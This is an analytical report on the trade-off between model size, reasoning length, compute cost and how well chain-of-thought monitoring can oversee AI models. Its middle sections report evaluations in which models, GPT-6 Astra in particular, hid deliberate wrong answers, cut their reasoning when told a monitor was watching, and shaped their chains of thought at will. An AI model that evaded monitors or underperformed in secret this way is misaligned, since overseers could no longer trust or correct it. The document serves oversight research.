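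The study has several limitations, most of which OpenAI states. OpenAI trained each model only once, so it can't separate the effect of size from random variation between training runs. The medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend, which suggests that this variation may have mattered. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. A small model that matches a large one on contest mathematics might fall well behind on an unfamiliar job, and the developer would then give up more for the same monitorability. OpenAI also did not consider elapsed time, and a user may not want to wait while a small model writes thousands of extra tokens.

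Replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons longer also works only where the two models' abilities overlap. If a developer needs what the best model can do at its highest effort, no smaller model can match that, however long it reasons.

Developers may be able to get some of the same benefit with less computation. OpenAI tried asking models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint or done anything "sketchy". The monitor did better when it could also read the new reasoning, especially if the original reasoning had been short. The replies alone helped less because the models were not forthcoming in them. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but the method has a practical advantage over a smaller model because the developer needs the extra computation only for answers it wants to inspect.

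### Whether larger models depend less on what they write

Before reasoning models existed, researchers already suspected that size and readable reasoning might conflict. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut short, altered or paraphrased models' written reasoning to see whether the answers changed. If an answer stays the same whatever the reasoning says, the reasoning probably did not produce it. On many tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning.

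A 2024 replication by Bentham and colleagues, described in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026), complicated that result. Its measure of faithfulness closely tracked accuracy, and small models looked much less unfaithful once the researchers corrected for models' preferences for particular answer choices. It was therefore unclear whether the test measured honesty in the reasoning or skill at the task.

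Xin, an independent researcher, designed an experiment to separate the two. Models tracked four letters in four boxes through between 2 and 24 swaps, writing the contents of every box after each swap. Xin then replaced one of the written states with a wrong one and let the model continue. A model that relied on its notes would carry the error through to its answer, and one that was really working in its activations would ignore it. She also had the models answer with no written steps at all. The results for the post-trained Qwen3 models, an openly available family from China's Alibaba, were as follows:

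| Parameters in the model's name | Answer followed the altered step | Correct without written steps, 2 swaps | Correct without written steps, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.8% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.4% | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| 4 billion | 91.3% | 46.3% | 4.8% |
| 8 billion | 94.1% | 44.7% | 5.1% |
| 14 billion | 99.6% | 58.3% | 3.9% |

Random guessing would be right about 4.2% of the time. On longer problems, then, no model in the table could do the task without written steps, and the larger ones relied on those steps almost completely. The two-swap problems suggest how this result and the seemingly opposite 2023 result could both be true. The largest model solved more than half of those problems without writing anything, compared with under a tenth for the smallest. Larger models seem to need written reasoning for fewer problems, but to make better use of it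 when they do need it.

That fits OpenAI's explanation, though a model can be too small for its reasoning to be worth reading. Even on problems where the 0.6-billion-parameter model had tracked the boxes correctly before the alteration, its answer followed the altered step only 44% of the time. OpenAI had also anticipated that very small models might use their reasoning less effectively. A developer who wants to oversee a model's reasoning should therefore look for a model small enough to need written steps but capable enough to use them.

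Xin's models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the task was artificial. Her test shows that an answer depends on the written steps, but not that the steps include everything that influenced it. For example, a model's answer could depend on every line of its written arithmetic even if the model left out why it falsified the total.

### Control over the chain of thought

Written reasoning is less useful to an observer if the model can shape it at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this with more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters or avoid certain relevant words. The 13 models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

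In two families of openly available models, larger models had somewhat better control, although the gains shrank as the models grew. Control fell quickly as models reasoned for longer. Both findings favour a small model with a long chain of thought, but the second probably matters more, and a developer could also get that benefit by having a large model reason for longer.

OpenAI treats the test as an early warning because it assumes that a model that can't control the style of its reasoning probably can't disguise the content either. But thinking in lower case is very different from hiding a plan, and the test could miss a kind of control that matters more. A model with good control also might never use it to deceive anyone. OpenAI concluded at the time that such control was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring, and promised to report how much of it future models have.

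### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model to be better aligned, and it added monitoring to all of the model's tool use.

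OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, which were sometimes nearly empty and often left out the evidence that a monitor needed. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning was still less informative than Sol's with the same number of tokens. The gap narrowed as the reasoning grew longer, but it did not close in every test. In one set of health questions, the testers added a patient's opinion that shifted Astra's answers. Even when Astra reasoned at length, it gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the opinion.

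Astra can also do more without a chain of thought. AISI found that, with no written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. OpenAI saw a similar jump in its own tests, including on problems that required an immediate numerical answer, which kept the model from writing its working in the answer itself.

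OpenAI's test of control, which looked at chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, produced these results:

| Model | Followed the instruction about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the testers told each model not to think about a trivia question while answering it. Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk and then gave the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol still mentioned the person it was thinking of.

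Astra sometimes wrote less reasoning without being told to. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy, and a monitor reading only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When the testers also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, it wrote much less, and in some successful attacks it wrote no reasoning. In a separate test, OpenAI told the models to answer questions wrongly on purpose and to hide it. The monitor detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

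OpenAI's monitors still worked well when they could also see Astra's actions. With full access, they caught every attack on the decoy, and a specialised monitor caught almost all of the sabotage in a simulation of OpenAI's own systems. Easily readable reasoning therefore helps most in catching misbehaviour that looks innocent from the outside, such as deliberately poor work, but only if the monitor is checking for it. The first layer of OpenAI's general-purpose monitoring system caught almost none of the deliberate wrong answers from either model.

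When a task was hard enough to need written reasoning, Astra could not hide that reasoning. OpenAI gave the models difficult mathematics problems to solve secretly during programming work, and a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always spotted Astra's attempts. This is good evidence that monitoring written reasoning still works, although models can now do more before they have to write.

GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI added to the system card later in September, is the closest thing to a current test of choosing a weaker model. It is far less capable than Astra at some dangerous tasks, with a 5.5% success rate at writing attacks on recently disclosed software flaws, compared with Astra's 31.5%. It also had much less control over its reasoning, and it did not become evasive when testers told it about the monitor. These results are encouraging for developers who would choose the less capable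 model of a generation, but they compare models by capability, not by known size, and come from tests in which OpenAI provoked the misbehaviour.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information, a technology publication, reported that the model used recurrent depth. In this design, a model runs text through some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next token. Each pass adds reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety researchers were alarmed, and that several OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm. According to Gizmodo, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the use of recurrent depth might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

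In 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that models that reason in their activations might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They recommended that developers that release such a model explain the decision in its system card. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author of the paper.

Pachocki called the reporting confused but did not deny that Astra used the technique. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra resembles a conventional model with at most twice as many layers as GPT-4, rather than one with unlimited hidden reasoning. Greenblatt's larger concern was that OpenAI or a rival could later increase the number of passes.

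OpenAI's safety overview acknowledges the loss of monitorability but doesn't mention recurrent depth. The system card comes closer, stating that OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the increase in control. It reports that control has risen with the ability to work without written reasoning. This doesn't settle the dispute, because recurrent depth could itself improve that ability. OpenAI could provide better evidence by training two otherwise identical models, one with the repeated passes and one without, and publishing a comparison.

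In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

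If monitorability falls because models are becoming more capable, as OpenAI believes, a developer should be able to recover some of it by choosing a less capable model. If recurrent depth is responsible, the developer should choose a model without it. Size is then a poor guide, because a small model that passes text through its layers many times could do as much unseen reasoning as a much larger conventional one.

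### Whether the trade-off still holds

A smaller model that reasons longer is probably easier to oversee than a larger one trained by the same methods. Astra's reasoning becomes more informative as it gets longer, and a less capable model from the same generation has less control over what it writes. But nobody has published a repeat of the 2025 comparison using models like Astra. OpenAI's system card compares Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at the same reasoning length and the same effort setting, not at the same capability. Astra would presumably need less reasoning than Sol to reach a given score, so the difference in how easy they are to oversee could be larger at equal capability than at equal length.

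Newer small models may be less readable than older ones. In OpenAI's earlier research, one small open model's control over its chain of thought fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Astra's control rose during that stage, and OpenAI does not yet know why. If the newer training methods teach this control, or better pretraining reduces the need to write out reasoning, a small model made in the same way might share Astra's faults. An older small model might be more readable, but it could be too weak to match the large model, however long it reasons.

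A convincing test would train models of several sizes with current methods, more than once each, and compare them at equal capability on long tasks that involve software tools. It would measure how well monitors did when they saw only the models' reasoning and when they also saw the actions, and whether the models could evade the monitors when told to. If the smaller models did no better than the larger ones on these measures, the money spent on the monitorability tax would be wasted.

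That would show which model is easier to oversee, but not whether the smaller one is easy enough to oversee. Schulz (2025) proposes a safety case that would set an absolute standard. The developer would have to show that the model has no dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought, and that monitoring would detect any that the chain of thought makes possible. AISI's mathematics test is a start on the first condition, but minutes of competition mathematics do not translate directly into the ability to sabotage a company's systems, so a developer would need to run the same kind of test on the dangerous tasks themselves. The smaller model would be worth its extra computation if, without written reasoning, it failed those tasks and the larger model passed.

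## How much more computation does the safer choice need?

A smaller model does less arithmetic per token, so it needs more computation than a larger one only if it writes enough extra tokens to outweigh that saving. In some recent comparisons the weaker model probably cost more than the stronger one, and in others it did nearly as well for a fifth of the price.

### The basic estimate

To write one token, a model multiplies each of its active parameters by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. They can be a small share of the total, because many large models send each token through only some of their parts. If P is the number of active parameters and n the number of tokens written, the computation for an answer is about

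C ≈ 2 × P × n.

Suppose a smaller model has P/k active parameters and writes m times as many tokens. Its computation is 2 × (P/k) × (m × n), or m/k times that of the larger model. The smaller model therefore uses more computation if it writes more than k times as many tokens.

These invented numbers show the rule at work:

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 100 billion |
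| Tokens written | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Operations | 1.6 quadrillion | 3.2 quadrillion |
| Tokens per second | 50 | 100 |
| Time to answer | 40 seconds | 160 seconds |

The smaller model is a quarter of the size of the larger one but writes eight times as many tokens, so it uses twice the computation. In Leike's terms, this is a performance tax of 100%. The two models would use the same amount of computation if the smaller one wrote 8,000 tokens.

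Users notice the delay more than the computation. Although the smaller model writes twice as fast, its answer takes four times as long. To finish in the same 40 seconds as the larger model, it could write only 4,000 tokens, which would take half the larger model's computation. A developer with impatient customers might therefore reject the smaller model even when it needs less computation.

### What the estimate leaves out

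The formula counts only the tokens a model generates, but the model also has to process its input. If the user in the example attaches a 20,000-token document, the larger model processes 22,000 tokens and the smaller one 36,000. The totals become 17.6 and 7.2 quadrillion operations, so the smaller model now needs less than half the computation. Long documents and short answers favour a smaller model, even if it generates more tokens than the larger one.

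Attention has the opposite effect. In this step, the model compares the token it is writing with every earlier token, so the computation grows with the length of the text. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, calculated the effect for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that uses about 1.72 billion parameters per token. After 16,000 tokens of text, attention adds another 1.88 billion multiplications for each new token, so the basic estimate is less than half the true figure. If the model starts with no text and writes 16,000 tokens, it compares each new token with half as many earlier tokens on average, and attention adds about 55% to the basic estimate. A small model that reasons at length will therefore usually reach break-even somewhat before the simple rule predicts.

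Arithmetic is also a small part of what a chip does. For every token, it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results from the conversation so far. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that Qwen3-1.7B, serving a single user on an Nvidia B300 data-centre chip, used 1,120 times as much energy per token as the arithmetic alone required. They attribute part of the excess to a fixed delay of more than a millisecond per token, however small the model. This delay undermines the break-even rule, which assumes that a model a quarter of the size uses a quarter of the resources per token.

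Operators spread this overhead by batching, which means serving several users in the same pass through the model. With 16 users, the energy per token fell by about two thirds, but each user waited three times as long for each token. Both authors work for a company that is designing a rival chip, and they tested a very small model with few users, so these ratios probably don't apply to a large commercial service. But in a large service too, stored results from a long chain of thought take up memory that the operator could have used to serve someone else.

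A developer can measure all this on its own machines. Outsiders must rely on prices, which can change while the computation stays the same. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a promotion that cut the price of the model's output by a third. In OpenAI's Fast mode, the same model runs up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model of that generation, by roughly 80% three weeks after launch. OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient serving, though Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

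### Where longer reasoning can replace size

In 2024, Snell and colleagues gave a small model extra inference compute to search for and revise answers to competition mathematics problems. At equal total compute, it could outperform a model about 14 times larger on problems it already had a fair chance of solving. On the hardest problems, the extra inference compute helped very little, and a larger model was a better use of compute.

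In OpenAI's 2025 monitorability study, the smaller models needed more total inference compute than the larger ones they matched. How much more depends on how fast scores rise with longer reasoning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord observes that 100 times as much inference compute often raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20% to about 80%, a pattern he found in several models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gains are roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase adds about 30 percentage points.

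That gives a rough way to predict the tax. If the smaller model trails the larger one by d points when both write the same number of tokens, it needs about 10^(d/30) times as many tokens to catch up. A gap of 10 points takes about twice as many tokens, 18 points about four times as many, and 27 points about eight times as many. The small model in the worked example is a quarter of the size, so it would save computation only if it trailed by less than about 18 points. The formula works only in the middle of the score range, and Ord notes that some models improve more slowly or stop short of 80%.

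The safer model needs much more extra computation when it has had far less training than the alternative. Ord cites two estimates that a model with a hundredth of the training compute needs about 1,000 times as much inference to make up for it. Suppose the better-trained model has ten times as many parameters and learned from ten times as much text. The smaller one then uses a tenth as much computation per token, but if it has to write 1,000 times as many tokens, it uses 100 times as much computation overall. Few developers would accept that increase, which limits the choice to models fairly close to the best one.

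The exchange also works better for some subjects than others. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumes was its starting point. He separated the improvement at equal length from the improvement that came with longer reasoning:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
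|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |

On the MATH problems, the longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens. It helped least on science questions, perhaps because a model that doesn't know a fact often can't work it out. Ord had only one pair of models to study, so the shares may differ for other models.

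*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models, mostly at AISI, with budgets of at least 5 million tokens per attempt, many times the usual limit. Scores on research-level mathematics, difficult expert questions and command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual limit. Cybersecurity scores also improved substantially, while gains on other benchmarks were weaker.

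Two of the researchers' findings are bad news for a developer who wants to fall back on an older model. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so the gap between generations may widen just when the developer is spending heavily to close it. On some benchmarks, results also depended a good deal on whether the researchers told the model after each attempt if its answer was correct. A customer with a real problem usually can't give that feedback, so the weaker model may gain less from repeated attempts than its benchmark scores suggest.

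In the same study, McFadyen and colleagues got good results from splitting the budget across several shorter attempts on question sets where the model didn't have to work in a changing computer environment. A developer could shorten the wait by running those attempts at the same time, provided it had some way to pick the best answer.

Spending more on an agent eventually stops helping. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined a chart from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents by the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long a person would need. As spending rose, each further increase added less to the length of task an agent could complete. GPT-5 cost about $10 on a 45-minute task ($13 per hour of human work) and about $240 on a two-hour task ($120 per hour), so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much.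 Ord warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may have been several times too high. Correcting them would lower both figures but leave the ratio much the same.

Developers can train away some wasteful reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers but gave a smaller reward when an answer was long compared with its other correct answers to the same problem. After only 100 steps of this training, a model with 7 billion parameters used about half as many tokens on school mathematics with similar accuracy. It used 30% fewer tokens on harder problems, where accuracy fell by one percentage point, and 16% fewer on competition problems, where accuracy rose slightly.

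A developer who chose the small model because it writes out its reasoning should be careful with this method. The model may learn to leave out tokens that a monitor needs, and Arora and Zanette measured accuracy but not how well the reasoning could be monitored.

### When the stronger model costs less

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, at medium effort, matched the best score of the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. Sonnet therefore wrote about 4.2 times as many tokens (1/0.24). By the break-even rule, Opus needed less computation to write its answers unless it has over 4.2 times as many active parameters as Sonnet. Anthropic has not disclosed either model's size, but a developer that chose Sonnet for this work might well have paid more for no better result.

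Artificial Analysis (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's price per token. But at maximum effort, the two cost about the same to run on the firm's coding index, and Astra scored two points higher, according to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. If both used a similar mix of input and output tokens, Astra needed about 40% as many tokens as Sol. Astra was also faster in OpenAI's test of operating a computer, where it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

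OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, which keeps the cost of running it low. OpenAI also gave short chains of thought as the main reason Astra is harder to monitor. The same change may therefore be partly responsible for both the savings and the loss of oversight.

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the less capable model is the bargain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as nearly matching Astra on coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price per token. A low price per token could still hide a high cost per task if the model rambled, so the per-task figures in BusinessToday's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* are more useful:

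| Test | GPT-6.1 Sol's score compared with Astra's | GPT-6.1 Sol's cost compared with Astra's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | Equal | About one-fifth |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | Within 2.1 points | About one-seventh |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Lower | $5.47 against $23.80 per task |

On the science test, Sol cost 23% as much as Astra. Its standard price per token is 20% of Astra's, so it probably used slightly more tokens. On OSWorld, Sol cost less than 20% as much as Astra. It may have used fewer tokens there or reused earlier input, for which OpenAI charges a tenth of Astra's rate. These prices don't prove that Sol uses a fifth of the computation, and they aren't evidence about whether it is easier to monitor.

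In all three pairs, the newer model cost less for a given result. Opus 4.5 came out after Sonnet 4.5, Astra after GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol after Astra. Three pairs is a small sample, and the developers supplied most of the figures. But the pattern fits OpenAI's monitorability study, in which the smaller models did not have newer training methods. A developer that goes back to an older model should expect to pay more for the same result, while one that picks a small model from the latest generation may save money.

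Whether two models count as equally capable depends on the test, too. In the figures Willison quotes, Astra is level with GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' general index, but Artificial Analysis' entry for 9 September had Astra six points ahead. A developer using the first figure would calculate a much lower tax for staying with Sol than one using the second.

### How long the tax lasts

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, but pays for inference with every answer. Ord therefore expects longer reasoning to be a lasting expense. He estimates that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. They could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training bill, but in October 2025 Ord thought that it was close to matching pretraining in size and that cheap gains from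 it would soon end. Further progress would then have to come mainly from letting models reason for longer.

The research organisation Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreed that harder tasks often need longer outputs but doubted that the cost would stay high. It estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. Developers lower it by training small models to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and using better software and chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

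Epoch AI was also sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had estimated it from a few points on OpenAI charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods may have improved the returns since. But Epoch's own estimate is rough too. Epoch concedes that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that there is probably a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found some support for both sides. The price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but much of the progress in the highest scores had depended on more expensive models.

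Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that an agent may use more computation because it is doing a bigger job. If a task twice as long costs twice as much, the agent is no less economical compared with a person. The post illustrates this with invented data and offers only a suspicion that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. The distinction is still useful for measuring a safety tax, which has to compare two models on the same job and so excludes the added cost of longer projects.

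If Epoch is right, a developer that is content with today's level of capability won't pay extra for long. If costs fall fivefold a year, the fall offsets a doubling of computation in about five months. If they fall tenfold, it does so in under four. Offsetting a tenfold increase in computation would take 12 to 17 months.

But the same improvements make the stronger model cheaper too. Suppose an answer costs $1 from the strong model and $2 from the weaker one, and both prices fall by 80%. The extra cost drops from $1 to 20 cents, but the tax is still 100%. That percentage falls only if small models improve faster than large ones, as GPT-6.1 Sol perhaps did. If Ord is right that new capability will come mostly from longer reasoning, a developer that wants its weaker model to keep up with the frontier will have to keep paying extra, and will pay more as customers ask for harder work.

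Chips may also run short before the savings arrive. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI considers a shortage of computing capacity likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long texts. A small model that reasons at length adds to the same kind of demand. If the safer model needs twice the computation per request, a developer with a fixed number of chips could serve only half as many requests, and would have to turn the other customers away or send them back to the stronger model.

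## How much capability is given up?

A developer that chose its second most capable model over its most capable one in 2026 often gave up four or five months of progress on broad measures of capability. On a particular job, the second model might have done just as well or been unable to do the job at all.

### Why one benchmark score misleads

The same two models can seem close in capability or far apart, depending on how hard the benchmark is. If both solve nearly every problem, researchers call the benchmark saturated, and choosing the weaker model appears to give up no capability. On a benchmark so hard that only the stronger model solves any problems, the weaker one appears to have none of the capability being tested.

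Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Opus 4.5, released a little over six months before Fable 5, scored below 10%. Judged by this test alone, going back half a year means giving up almost all of the capability.

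A broad average can make the gap look small. The Decoder put Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at 5.7%. That probably understates the gap, because Fable 5's safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to Opus 4.8. A 5.7% higher score also doesn't mean 5.7% more useful work.

### The loss in months

One way around this is to ask how long ago the best available model was as good as the weaker one is now. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows this comparison. Epoch AI built it because benchmark saturation had made it harder to compare leading models by any single score. The index combines at least four benchmark scores per model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

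The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and earlier estimates were closer to 15. A gap between two models therefore converts into a delay:

delay in months = 12 × gap in points / 14.

OpenAI's best model of April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, scores 161.7, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. The gap of 5.3 points is worth 4.5 months at 14 points a year, or 4.2 months at 15. OpenAI released the two models 4.4 months apart. The close match is not very surprising, because both models set records when they came out and the trend describes how fast records rise. For models that were not record holders, the delay and the calendar can disagree:

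| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Delay in months | When the weaker model came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 months earlier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 5.9 | 5.1 | 8 weeks earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 12 days earlier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6 weeks later |

Opus 4.8 was released less than two weeks before Fable 5 but was about four months behind it in general capability. If Anthropic had released only Opus 4.8 in June 2026, its customers would have had roughly the capability that the best models offered in February. Six weeks later, Opus 5 had nearly closed that gap.

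These delays are rough estimates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, a range equal to about five months of progress. Comparisons between two models are probably somewhat more certain, since many of the same tests feed into both scores. But a gap as small as the one between Opus 5 and Fable 5 could easily be zero.

### Half the time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a second estimate in units that are easier to picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calculates the horizon by fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time each task takes a human expert.

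If horizons double every D months, a model that is g months behind has a horizon of

h(weaker) = h(stronger) × 2^(−g/D).

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete at a given reliability was doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a model four months older than the newest can complete tasks half as long, and one a year older can complete tasks an eighth as long. If the doubling time were six months, the model four months older could complete tasks 63% as long.

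Halving the horizon doesn't mean the model fails half its work. In this invented example, the stronger model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. The weaker model's success curve has the same shape, but its 50% horizon is five hours.

| Length of task for a person | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% | 97% | 1.5% |
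| 2 hours | 80% | 69% | 14% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 36% | 29% |
| 160 hours | 8% | 5% | 43% |

A user with short tasks would hardly notice the switch to a less capable model. The success rate drops by the most percentage points on tasks of medium difficulty, but the proportional drop is largest on the hardest tasks, where even the stronger model usually fails.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, presumably in part because few of them are long. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. The method is therefore weakest for the newest and strongest models, the ones a cautious developer would most like to compare.

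The estimated human times also contain errors. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting them could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR expects the errors to inflate the horizons of the most capable models most, so the true gap between the two models may be smaller than the measured one. Errors that inflated both horizons equally would not affect the comparison.

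An average horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. It also cited an OpenAI finding that a model's success on freelance programming jobs did not depend on how much the jobs paid. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with half the horizon has half the value to customers.

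### Open problems and routine work

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extremely difficult test made up of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered significant and hard. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof for errors. Epoch AI gave each model one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

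A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra took 15 hours and $218 to disprove one statement with a counterexample, and 16 hours and $247 to prove another. A developer that kept to Sol would have scored three percentage points lower, but would have had neither of Astra's two solutions.

Two problems are a small basis for comparison, but Astra's success on them was not luck. It solved the first in all six of Epoch AI's attempts and the second in all four, including later attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Sol is harder to judge because it had only one try at each. With a 50% chance of solving each problem, it would have missed both a quarter of the time.

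The budget also contributed to Sol's failure, since every attempt ran out of money before it had a verified proof. At September prices, Sol's $300 bought about two and a half times as many tokens as Astra's, but that was still not enough. A model may also find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code.

The tasks that count as a total loss change quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. These results don't show that other models had caught up with Astra on Epoch AI's test, because attempts made outside the test did not follow its fixed budget.

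Companies that sell cheaper models say that customers give up much less capability on everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, recommends Astra for customers' hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition. OpenAI also said that many of its employees use Sol by default. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in September that Claude Opus 5.5 matches Fable on most tasks.

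Some independent evidence suggests that a cheaper model can come close to the flagship, a claim companies have an obvious reason to stress when they launch one. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 the highest scores it had measured on two tests of office-type work, but considered it effectively tied with the cheaper Opus 5.

A model that matches the best one on most tasks may still deliver much less value. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 95 routine tasks worth one unit each and five hard tasks worth 20 units each. A weaker model that does all of the routine tasks and none of the hard ones completes 95% of the tasks but delivers only 95 of the 195 units, a little under half. An office with only routine tasks would lose nothing by using the same model.

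### What happens as smaller models improve

A weaker model bought today may be as good as the best model of last year. Epoch AI's index has several examples:

| Smaller or cheaper model | Index score | Earlier record holder | Index score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (April 2026) | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 12 months |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (March 2026) | 149.3 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 7 months |
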